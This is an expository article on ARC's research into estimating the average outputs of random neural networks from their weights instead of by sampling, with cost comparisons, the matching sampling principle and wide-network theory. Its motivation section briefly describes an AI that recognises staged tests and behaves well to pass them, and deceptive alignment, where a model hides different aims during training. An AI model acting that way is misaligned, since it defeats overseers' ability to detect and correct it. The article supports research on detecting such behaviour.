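# Heuristic estimation of the outputs of random and small neural networks

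## What is being estimated, and how is an estimate scored?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Many questions about a network are about averages over its inputs, such as how large its error is on average or how often its output lands in an unwanted range. The usual way to estimate such an average is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, studies how to calculate an approximate average from the weights instead. An older name for this kind of calculation is a heuristic estimate, because it gives a best guess without a proof that the guess is close. Most of the tests so far use small networks with random weights, where anyone with enough computing time can check an answer.

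### The network

The test network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Its input is a list of n numbers. A weight matrix, an n-by-n table of constants, turns the list into n new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. A simple function then acts on each sum separately. The n results form the first hidden layer, and each position in it is a neuron. Each later hidden layer is computed the same way from the layer before it, with its own matrix. The network's width is n, and its depth is L, the number of hidden layers.

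The main source for the random version of the problem is the work of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their networks end with one more matrix and no function after it, so a network of depth L has L + 1 matrices. With four hidden layers the whole function is

M(x) = W₅ ReLU(W₄ ReLU(W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)))).

The simple function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The problem is difficult only because of this clipping. Without it, the five matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the average output over inputs centered on zero would be zero.

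Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the factor of 2 so that image classifiers with many layers would train reliably. Suppose the sums that enter one layer have variance v and are symmetric around zero. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the mean square of its outputs is v/2. A neuron in the next layer adds up n of these outputs, each multiplied by a weight of variance s, so its sum has variance n × s × v/2. This equals v only when s = 2/n. Any other choice multiplies the variance of the sums by a constant factor at every layer, and these factors compound. An earlier rule, derived for networks without ReLU, set the weight variance to 1/n. With ReLU, that rule halves the variance of the sums at each layer, leaving about a billionth of it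 after thirty layers. In the paper's experiments, a 30-layer network did not train at all with the earlier rule but did train with the new one.

### The average in question

The n input numbers are also random, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all such inputs, given its weights. The answer is a list of n numbers, one for each output neuron.

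The quantity being estimated is the average output of a single network over its inputs, with the weights held fixed. Physicists call this a "quenched" average, and call an average over the weights themselves "annealed". The annealed average needs no estimate because it is zero by symmetry. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last matrix reverses the output, and the reversed matrix is exactly as probable as the original. A single network's average is generally not zero and depends on every one of its weights, of which there are 327,680 at width 256 with four hidden layers. Wu and colleagues point out that almost all of the large literature on wide random networks fixes the input and varies the weights. They vary the network only when scoring, by averaging the squared errors of their estimates over several random networks.

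The problem has an exact solution for networks with one hidden layer. Each sum entering that layer combines independent Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, and a short formula gives the average of a clipped Gaussian. From the second hidden layer on, the sums combine correlated clipped numbers and are no longer exactly Gaussian. AIcrowd, which hosts ARC's 2026 contest on this problem, tells entrants that the networks in the contest, which are deeper, have no closed formula.

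Expected losses and probabilities can also be expressed as averages. If each output is treated as a simple loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, then the average output is the network's expected loss. Other losses that depend only on the output can be handled the same way by applying the loss as a final function. A probability is the average of a function that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

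### Sampling and its error

Monte Carlo sampling is the obvious method and the baseline for any other. It draws N independent inputs, runs the network on each, and averages the outputs. If one output neuron has variance σ² across inputs, the sum of its N outputs has variance Nσ², because variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The estimate is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals this variance, as the lecture notes *Monte Carlo error I* show.

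The typical error is the square root of that figure, and it shrinks slowly, since four times the work only halves it. But the rate is the same however many inputs the function has, which is a large part of why sampling is the default. Caflisch (1998), in *Monte Carlo and quasi-Monte Carlo methods*, compares sampling with using a regular grid of points, where even the coarsest grid in 20 dimensions takes more than a million points. For a network with 256 inputs, the same grid would need 2²⁵⁶ points, a number with 78 digits.

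ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives an output variance σ² of around 1 under the 2/n rule, but the variance differs somewhat between networks and depths. An error of 0.001 therefore means slightly different things depending on the network and its depth. Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the mean squared error by σ². Sampling with N inputs then has a variance-normalized error of 1/N on every network, so a method with a normalized error of 0.001 is as accurate as sampling with 1,000 inputs.

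Scoring an estimate requires the true average, but there is no formula for it, so researchers use the average over a very large sample as the reference value. Wu and colleagues used 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. By the rule just given, this reference value has a normalized error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the errors of the methods being tested.

A single score doesn't show one difference between sampling and deterministic calculation. The spread of the sampled outputs gives an estimate of σ², and so an error bar, without extra samples. A deterministic calculation gives the same answer every time, so all of its error is bias. Repeating the calculation doesn't reduce this error, and the answer alone doesn't indicate how large it is.

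### Counting the cost

An estimate's accuracy means little unless we also know how much computation it took. The unit of computation here is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Counting FLOPs is less natural than measuring wall-clock time, but wall-clock time depends on the machine and on how carefully someone wrote the code.

Nearly all the work in a run is matrix multiplication. By the textbook rule in UT Austin's *Counting flops*, a weighted sum of n numbers costs 2n FLOPs, n for the multiplications and n for the additions. A layer has n such sums, so one matrix costs 2n². At width 256 that comes to 131,072 FLOPs. A network with four hidden layers has five matrices, and one run costs 655,360. (The four rounds of ReLU add about a thousand comparisons, which one can ignore.) The price of accuracy by sampling then looks like this:

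| Runs | FLOPs | Normalized error | Typical error, as a share of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 655,360 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 66 million | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 655 billion | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 2³⁴ (the reference) | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000008 |

In every row, compute multiplied by normalized error equals 655,360. Another method beats sampling on this network at a given compute budget if its own product is smaller. For example, a method that uses as much compute as 100 runs needs a normalized error below 0.01 to beat sampling.

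Conventions for counting operations differ. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. AIcrowd's *FLOP counting model*, which the contest uses, counts that step as one operation instead of two, so the same run has half the FLOP count. If both methods in a comparison consist mostly of matrix multiplication, the choice of convention hardly affects which one wins, but a FLOP figure from the contest is not directly comparable with one from the paper.

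### Deducing an average and inferring it

ARC calls the alternative to sampling "mechanistic" estimation. ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that the word has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the function's structure, whereas sampling is a form of induction, in which one observes some cases and assumes the rest are like them.

An example from ARC shows how sampling differs from mechanistic estimation. Suppose a function takes a string of n bits, and a rough first argument suggests that its average is 0 but reveals nothing else about it. Someone then evaluates the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred checked inputs contribute 1 each and all the others keep their presumed value of 0. For 20-bit strings, that is about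 0.0001.

If the hundred inputs were chosen at random, the first answer is almost certainly better, and ARC does not dispute this. The example illustrates what counts as evidence for a mechanistic estimator, which may run the function but may treat each result as evidence only about that input. If the function does return 1 everywhere, ARC thinks there must be a short explanation of why, and that the estimator may answer 1 only when it is given that explanation along with the weights. ARC's matching sampling principle is the open conjecture that mechanistic estimators with such help can always do at least as well as sampling. For random MLPs, ARC expects no help to be necessary, because independent random weights have no hidden design to explain.

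In practice, a mechanistic estimator for an MLP starts from the input distribution, which is known exactly, and approximates the joint distribution of the neurons' values at each layer in turn, without running the network on any inputs. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order terms that measure departure from a Gaussian shape.

As a rule of thumb, a method is mechanistic if it involves no random or pseudorandom sampling, though ARC warns that this is not entirely correct. For example, for activation functions other than ReLU, Wu and colleagues computed certain one-dimensional averages by evaluating a function at 100 fixed points, and they acknowledge that this step is arguably not mechanistic. The term is also distinct from mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a network do and mostly aims at an account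 that people can follow. An explanation in ARC's sense could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it.

### Why read behavior off the weights?

ARC is interested in questions such as whether there are unusual situations in which a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control, rather than in the average output of a random network for its own sake. When ARC announced the contest in 2026, it suggested that running such a system on a great many inputs might not settle the question, because the system may not fall for "honey pots", or staged opportunities to misbehave. It could recognize the test and behave well in order to pass.

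Rarity is a separate obstacle and would remain even if the system were hiding nothing. ARC imagines a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and observing it once would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply them. This method requires knowing that the conditions are independent, and in a real network that would require analyzing the weights.

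The same concern applies to ordinary training, which adjusts a network according to its performance on sampled inputs. A dangerous event that never appears in the sample does not affect the result. ARC hopes eventually to train networks against a calculated average in which such events would be properly weighted. It also hopes to catch deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well throughout training but actually has different aims.

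ARC starts with random MLPs because every trained network began as a random one, even though a random MLP has no aims to conceal and its inputs, unlike a deployed system's, follow a formula. ARC compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, following the network through training, to be much harder.

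## Why is sampling at equal compute the standard to beat?

A mechanistic estimate comes without an error bar, so a bad one can go unnoticed. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) gives the example of estimating how many ways there are to fill a 9-by-9 Sudoku grid correctly. Treating all 27 rules (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) as independent gives about 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are already correct, and treating only the row and column rules as independent, gives about 15,218. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so the second estimate, though about half a billion times larger than the first, is still too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

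Until 2025, ARC had no benchmark for judging whether a mechanistic estimate was good enough. It then settled on matching the accuracy of random sampling given the same computing time. Researchers can test whether an estimate meets this standard by experiment, or sometimes by proof, and the standard sets a definite target at every compute budget. ARC later credited this change of goal for its results on random MLPs. The general algorithm dated from 2022, but ARC worked out the details that made it accurate while trying to beat sampling.

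### The matching sampling principle

In full, the matching sampling principle runs as follows. Let M be an architecture, meaning a fixed design such as an MLP of a given width and depth, and let θ be its parameters. The function M_θ takes a string x of random bits and returns a number. An estimator G receives θ, a tolerance ε, and advice π, which is a description of the network's structure. In ARC's first version, every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, some advice no longer than a constant multiple of θ makes G meet these conditions for every ε > 0:

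- **Time:** G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
- **Error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)].
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

Here 1/ε² corresponds to the number of samples, N. With ε = 0.01, the estimator gets roughly the time of 10,000 runs and must reach a variance-normalized error of at most 1/10,000. The O in the time limit allows any constant factor, so an estimator ten times slower than sampling at every budget would satisfy the principle but still lose to sampling in every comparison at equal FLOPs.

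The requirement on method is still informal, and banning randomness would not capture it. A pseudorandom generator can replace the random inputs with a fixed list, but Gabriel Wu points out that the algorithm still generalizes from cases it has checked to cases it has not. Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), lets an estimator choose at random which cases to examine, but applies the ban on such generalizing to every part of a network and every object computed from it. ARC's researchers find this clear enough to work with, but nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole until someone defines "mechanistic".

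### Advice that contains the answer

The first version has a loophole. The advice can be the average output, written to enough digits, and G can meet the limits on time and error by copying it, without explaining anything about the network.

ARC repairs this by giving the function a second input, a random context c, and asking for the average over x once c is known. The advice has to be fixed before c is drawn. The error condition becomes

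E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average. Advice about as long as θ cannot list all these averages, so it has to contain information that helps across contexts.

The condition covers a typical context c rather than every context because the architecture could treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Success on every c would then require estimating the average output of even the hardest program, with no advice about it, and ARC considers this too much to ask.

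Random MLPs fit the repaired version because the weights are the context c, θ is empty, and no advice is needed. Wu and colleagues take the average over c by averaging the squared error over several random networks. In a trained network, the learned weights belong in θ and something has to produce the advice, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version in which a second algorithm must do this during training with comparable compute.

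### Does every discrepancy have a cause?

ARC argues that an estimator that isn't allowed to generalize could still match sampling, though this isn't obvious. Its example is a circuit with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1. A rough calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling about 10,000 inputs gives a typical error of 0.005, which is small enough to detect the difference.

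If a coin flip had decided the output for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, the average would typically fall within 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of one half. A gap of 0.01 is more than 20 trillion times larger, so something about the circuit must be producing it.

One possibility is that different gates share inputs. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because the output is 1 whenever all three bits are 1. Advice that identifies the shared bit lets the estimator correct this without running the circuit. Another possibility is that only ten of the 100 bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases. If a coin flip set the output for each case, the average would typically differ from one half by about 0.016, so an average of 0.49 would be unremarkable. If the advice lists just those ten bits, the estimator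 can run the circuit on all 1,024 cases and get the exact average, using about a tenth of the sampler's 10,000 runs.

The ten-bit circuit also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. Suppose there is time to run m of the 1,024 cases. The estimator uses those results and counts every other case as one half. Averaged over circuits of this kind, its normalized squared error is (1024 − m)/1024², compared with 1/m for sampling. With ten runs, the estimator's error is about 100 times smaller, mainly because one half was a good guess to begin with. With 512 runs, the errors are 1/2,048 and 1/512, so it is only four times smaller. Each remaining output is random and can only be found by running that case. ARC expects many functions to have a range of budgets where the advantage over sampling is this small. It hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure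 to exploit.

When there is no hidden structure, the default guess can be very accurate. Winer asks for the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores behave like coin flips, the average is around 1/32,768 in size, so answering "zero" without computing anything is about as accurate as sampling a billion numbers. Winer concedes that the guess could be terrible if the scores don't behave this way. ARC holds that there would then be an argument showing why, which could be supplied as advice.

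The no-coincidence principle is the general claim that any outcome too unlikely to be chance has a reason behind it. It is plausible, but ARC's use of it is hard to test. According to ARC, if an estimator still does worse than sampling even with its advice, the advice must have been incomplete. No single failure would then count against the claim, so the evidence has to come from repeated successes on problems with real structure. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

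A discrepancy may also come from how a network was selected rather than from its structure. If someone tries a huge number of random circuits and keeps the one whose average is furthest from one half, the gap will be far larger than expected for a single random circuit because of the search, not because of anything in the circuit's design. ARC therefore allows advice that the parameters are unlucky, even though the estimator can't verify it. If advice had to be verifiable, ARC would want to multiply the permitted running time by the length of θ, which is at least 327,680 for a network with that many weights.

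A cause can also exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can learn more from its code than from running it. Sampling works on the scrambled program exactly as before, but an estimator that has only the scrambled code gains nothing from reading it. This doesn't contradict the principle, which only requires that good advice exist, because the advice could include the original program. But it does rule out any general method of extracting the advice from finished weights, which is why ARC wants to collect it during training. The coincidence argument is a good reason to think that large discrepancies have causes, but a much weaker reason to think that those causes have short descriptions an algorithm can use in the time allowed.

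### The first solved case: random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved to this standard involves no advice. Given k random unit vectors v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the share of directions x whose product vₜ·x with every vector is at least zero. Each vector restricts x to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Apart from a reversal of signs, this share is the probability that a single-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros.

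Any fixed direction has a one-half chance of lying in each random half-space, so the share of directions lying in all k half-spaces averages 2⁻ᵏ over all possible sets of vectors. The share for a particular set differs from this average. For two half-spaces it is exactly 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ = v₁·v₂ measures how closely the two vectors align, but there is no comparable formula for many half-spaces.

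Let hₜ(x) equal 1 if x lies in half-space t and 0 if it does not. The product h₁h₂⋯h_k is then 1 exactly on the intersection, and the share is its average. ARC's algorithm approximates the product by a polynomial, one factor at a time:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next hₜ. Replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, where "closest" means the smallest mean squared difference over random directions.
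3. After the last half-space, calculate the polynomial's average exactly.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ N, where n is the number of input variables and N is the number of samples used by the sampler it is compared with. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 samples allow degree 2 and a million allow degree 3. A polynomial of degree d has on the order of nᵈ coefficients, so the algorithm stores at most about one number per sample.

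For two half-spaces, the degree-0 estimate is 1/4 whatever the vectors are. For degree 1, we can take x to be Gaussian, because only its direction matters. The best linear approximation to h₁ is then 1/2 + 0.399 v₁·x. Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π), which differs from the exact formula by a term of order ρ³. For random vectors in 100 dimensions, |ρ| is typically about 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, the linear estimate is 0.26592 and the true share is 0.26594. Sampling 10,000 directions would give a typical error of 0.004.

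ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which Hilton, Robinson and colleagues published in May 2026, explains why such a low degree is enough. Partway through the calculation, the remaining factors form a random function whose distribution is known. Details of the current polynomial matter only as far as they overlap with that function. Random half-spaces are equally likely to face any direction, so the overlap at degree d is spread evenly over roughly nᵈ independent polynomials, and each accounts for only about 1/nᵈ of the total. Discarding everything above degree d therefore adds a squared error of order 1/nᵈ⁺¹. Since d is the largest degree that fits the compute budget, nᵈ⁺¹ exceeds N, so this error is no larger than sampling's 1/N, up to a constant.

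Matching sampling's speed was harder, because finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression involves a table with N rows and N columns. The running time therefore grows as N², while sampling's grows only as N. ARC avoided the table by writing the polynomials in Hermite form, as sums of standard polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. This reduces the running time to order kN(log N)², against knN for sampling. The method is slower than sampling only at extreme accuracy, when 1/ε exceeds 2^√n.

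All of this depends on symmetry. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces drawn from a Gaussian distribution that favors some directions over others, or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

ARC extended the method to other random products. One is the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula made of many short clauses, such as "A or B or not C", joined by "and". Another is the permanent of a random matrix, which is computed by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products over all possible choices. In the 2025 announcement, ARC listed both problems as solved, the permanent for matrices with entries of −1 or 1, and said it aimed to publish details within months.

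The May 2026 post is an interim update with ARC's internal notes attached, and a full paper may not appear for some time. Matching sampling on permanents of matrices of −1s and 1s turned out to be trivial, because the products in the sum are uncorrelated with each other. For an n-by-n matrix, answering "zero" is as accurate as n! samples, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. ARC is still well behind sampling on the harder version, where the entries are 0 and 1. For half-spaces and for formulas with three terms per clause, its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

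### Is plain Monte Carlo a fair opponent?

Half-spaces also show how weak the baseline can be. With 50 half-spaces, the share of directions that lie in all of them is around 10⁻¹⁵. A million random directions would almost certainly all miss, and the estimate would be zero. As Wu and colleagues note, sampling with N samples does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below 1/N. A method can therefore pass ARC's test in this range without showing how small the share is.

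Some samplers are more efficient than plain random sampling. Importance sampling draws more often from the inputs that matter most, then reweights the results to correct for this. For volumes, the improvement can be very large. *Volume of quasi-homogeneous sublevel sets* (2026) describes samplers that take a random walk inside a convex body and compare a series of nested bodies, so that no single step has to land in a tiny region by chance. They estimate the volume to any chosen relative error in time that grows only polynomially with the dimension. These samplers apply to ARC's problem because an intersection of half-spaces, cut off at the unit sphere, is a convex body. They are therefore a more relevant comparison than plain sampling for the claim that calculation beats sampling.

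ARC replies that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat any sampling method, because it could exploit the same structure in the function that gives a clever sampler its advantage. Wu and colleagues state a version of this as a conjecture, which they call bold. It covers every estimation procedure, provided the mechanistic estimator is also given information about how any trained parameters came about. It would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

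The matching sampling principle nearly implies the part about samplers. We can treat the whole procedure of any unbiased sampler as a single function of its random bits. The average of that function is the quantity we want, and its variance is the sampler's expected squared error. Applied to this function with ε = 1, the principle implies that a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as the sampler in about the time the sampler takes to run once. ARC uses a similar argument to remove ε from the principle, but acknowledges a gap in it, which is that one estimator would have to work for every number of samples combined into the function.

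However, this reply depends on an unproved principle and on the estimator having access to a description of the function. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (2026) cites proofs from the 1980s that a deterministic algorithm needs exponential time to approximate the volume of a convex body, even roughly, if it can only test whether given points lie inside the body. Random-walk samplers avoid exponential time using the same tests. The paper gives an efficient deterministic method for a hypercube cut by a fixed number of constraints of a certain kind, when those constraints are given explicitly.

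An estimation method should at least beat plain Monte Carlo, but one that does may not beat better samplers, so it has to be tested against them separately. For random MLPs, Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points evenly, and found it only 1 to 10 times better than plain sampling. However, quasi-Monte Carlo doesn't use the network's weights, and a sampler that did might do better.

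## What does the theory of infinitely wide networks predict?

The theory of random networks in the limit of infinite width is much older than ARC's problem. It holds the input fixed and varies the weights, which is the reverse of what ARC needs, so it can't give the average output of a particular network. But it predicts how large such averages usually are and how much of a network's output varies with the input, which determines how many samples are needed to estimate the average accurately.

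### The Gaussian-process limit

The input here is fixed and the weights are drawn at random. Given the values in one hidden layer, each sum entering the next layer is a linear combination of independent Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Under the 2/n rule, its variance is twice the mean square of the hidden layer's values. At finite width this mean square is random, because it depends on the earlier weights, and all the sums entering the next layer share it. As the width grows, the mean square averages over more neurons and converges to a fixed number, so the sums become independent Gaussians.

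The same argument shows that the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, with covariances that one can compute layer by layer. A random function whose outputs are jointly Gaussian at any set of inputs is called a Gaussian process.

Radford Neal described the limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) by widening the layers one after another. Hanin proved it for hidden layers that all widen together, and for any weight distribution with finite moments, in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021). Hanin also corrects a slip in Neal's thesis. Two outputs of the same network are dependent at finite width because they share a hidden layer, but Neal treated them as independent because separate weights feed them.

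Lee and colleagues used the infinite-width limit of neural networks to make predictions. This limit is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and conditioning it on training data gives predictions without training any network. With 50,000 training images of handwritten digits, the Gaussian process for ReLU networks classified 98.75% of test images correctly, compared with 98.64% for their best trained ReLU network.

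### How quickly do two inputs become alike?

To get from this theory to averages over inputs, consider two independent Gaussian inputs passing through the same network. In 256 dimensions, their lengths are nearly equal and their correlation is typically within about 0.06 of zero, so we can start from a correlation of c = 0. The 2/n rule keeps the variance of every sum at 2, so only the correlation changes from layer to layer. In the limit of infinite width, one ReLU layer turns c into

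c′ = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c))/π.

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) derives this formula from the slope of c′ as a function of c. The slope is twice the probability that two Gaussians with correlation c are both positive, which is the two-half-space probability again, 1/4 + arcsin(c)/(2π). Integrating the slope gives the formula up to a constant. Identical inputs must stay identical, so c = 1 gives c′ = 1, which fixes the constant.

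Starting from 0, the formula gives 0.318, then 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681. Even two unrelated inputs become more alike at every layer, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive mean that both inputs share.

The correlation also gives the size of the average output. The square of a network's average output equals the average of M(x)M(x′) over pairs of independent inputs x and x′. Across random networks, this product averages 2c, where c is the correlation after the last hidden layer. The mean square of an output is 2, so the remaining 2(1 − c) is the variance over inputs, which is what sampling has to average away. In the limit of infinite width, the split is as follows:

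| Hidden layers | Correlation c | Variance of the average, across networks | Variance over inputs | Normalized error of guessing zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.834 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.929 | 1.86 | 0.14 | 13 |
| 32 | 0.975 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 39 |

With one hidden layer, a network's average output has variance 2/π, or about 0.64. Guessing zero for every network therefore has a mean squared error of 0.64, while using a single run has an error of 1.36. Guessing zero is about as accurate as averaging two runs, and it requires no computation. With four hidden layers, the two errors have swapped, so one run is better than guessing zero. At 32 layers, most of the output is the same whatever the input, so a single run estimates the average fairly well.

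Raw errors are therefore hard to compare across depths. With the same number of inputs, the raw error of sampling is about 27 times smaller at 32 layers than at one layer.

### The rate at large depth, and a misleading match

Near c = 1 the recursion simplifies. Write g for 1 − c. To leading order, each layer turns g into g − 0.300 g^(3/2), where 0.300 is 2√2/(3π). It follows that 1/√g increases by about 0.150 per layer. After L layers, 1/√g is about 0.150 L, which gives

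1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2L²) ≈ 44.4/L².

Hayou and colleagues prove that this holds as L goes to infinity. For smooth activation functions such as tanh (an S-shaped curve), they find a slower decline, proportional to 1/L, when the weight and bias variances are tuned so that small differences between inputs neither grow nor shrink.

At L = 32, the ReLU formula gives 0.043 for 1 − c, which is very close to a measurement from ARC's contest. The contest networks have 32 layers of 256 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*), and the target is the average activation after the ReLU (AIcrowd, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*). These activations have a mean square of 1 instead of 2, so their variance over inputs should be 1 − c. One team's write-up, *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results*, reports that the variance of a single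 sample is about 0.0405 on the public networks.

The match is a coincidence, because 32 layers is not deep enough for the formula. Iterating the exact recursion 32 times gives 1 − c = 0.025, so the formula is about 70% too high. It leaves out the starting value of 1/√g, which is 1, and the faster growth in the early layers. Together these have the same effect as about ten extra layers, which gives 44.4/42² = 0.025. The infinite-width limit therefore underestimates the contest figure by more than a third. Differences in length between inputs, which the recursion ignores, add only about 0.002.

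The recursion fits better for the 8-layer networks of the contest's warm-up round, where it predicts a variance of 0.166. According to AIcrowd's *ground truth* page, the sampling noise in the reference answers is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a billion samples. That implies a variance of roughly 0.2, apparently for networks of this size.

### What the limit leaves out

In the infinite-width limit, each average output of a network with four hidden layers is a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.36. The limit doesn't determine which value this network's weights produced. Without looking at the weights, the best estimate is zero, and the table shows how inaccurate that estimate is.

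Using even a little information from the weights can make an estimate much more accurate. In a wide network with one hidden layer, every hidden neuron has nearly the same average activation, 1/√π or about 0.564, so an output's average is close to 0.564 times the sum of the last-layer weights that feed it. At width 256, the normalized error of this estimate is about 0.0009. This is as accurate as using 1,100 samples, and it takes a quarter of the computation needed to run the network once.

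The shortcut stops working in deeper networks because the hidden neurons no longer have similar averages. With four hidden layers, the same calculation has a normalized error of about 1.1, slightly worse than the error from using one sample. To do better, an estimator has to calculate the differences between the neurons' averages, which depend on all the earlier matrices.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that the correlation between outputs at different inputs falls exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero over a standard Gaussian. The proof uses a Hermite expansion to write the correlation map as a power series in c with nonnegative coefficients. The constant term is the activation's squared mean divided by its mean square. For ReLU this is 1/π, which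 is the 0.318 from the first step. Subtracting ReLU's mean, about 0.399, removes the constant term, so uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated in the infinite-width limit.

For such a shifted ReLU, the average output would be zero at infinite width, and at finite width its variance across networks would be of order 1/n. Guessing zero would then be about as accurate as averaging a number of samples proportional to n. ReLU is a harder test in this respect because its average outputs are large and must be estimated.

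Dunbar and Aaronson instead apply the theory to ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, a formal relative of the no-coincidence principle. The conjecture concerns random circuits with a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance. Defining what is unlikely requires random circuits with nearly independent outputs, and Dunbar and Aaronson propose using wide networks with zero-mean activations. For most activation functions, however, their guarantee requires the width to grow exponentially with depth before the finite-width terms become negligible.

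### Corrections for finite width

At finite width n, the mean square of a layer's values still varies from one random network to another. For ReLU, each layer multiplies it by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The 5 is the variance of twice the square of a standard Gaussian clipped at zero, which has mean 1 and mean square 6. Over L layers, these factors compound to give a relative variance of about 5L/n. The variation therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n, rather than on width alone.

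Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, shows that at fixed depth, the odd-order cumulants of the outputs over random weights are zero and those of even order k are at most of order n^(1−k/2). The fourth cumulant is therefore at most of order 1/n and the sixth at most of order 1/n². In the cases Hanin solves, each extra factor of 1/n comes with a factor of the depth L, so a deep network can be far from Gaussian even when it is wide. The size of the effect depends on the activation function. The coefficient that is 5 for ReLU networks is only 2/3 for tanh-like networks.

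*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida based on research with Hanin, sorts networks by the same ratio, L/n. When the ratio is close to zero, the infinite-width theory is enough. When it is small but not negligible, the book adds the first correction, of order 1/n. The ratio is 1/64 for a 4-layer network of width 256 and 1/8 for the contest's 32-layer networks.

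At a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8, the corrections are large. Hanin found that if the width and depth of a ReLU network grow together at a fixed ratio, the output at a given input is a Gaussian number multiplied by an independent log-normal one (a number whose logarithm is Gaussian). At a ratio of 1/8, the squared size of the output varies between networks by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction (one standard deviation). The variance over inputs should vary by a similar factor. The average over a modest set of networks could therefore differ from 0.025 by enough to give the contest's 0.0405. This explanation is plausible but not established.

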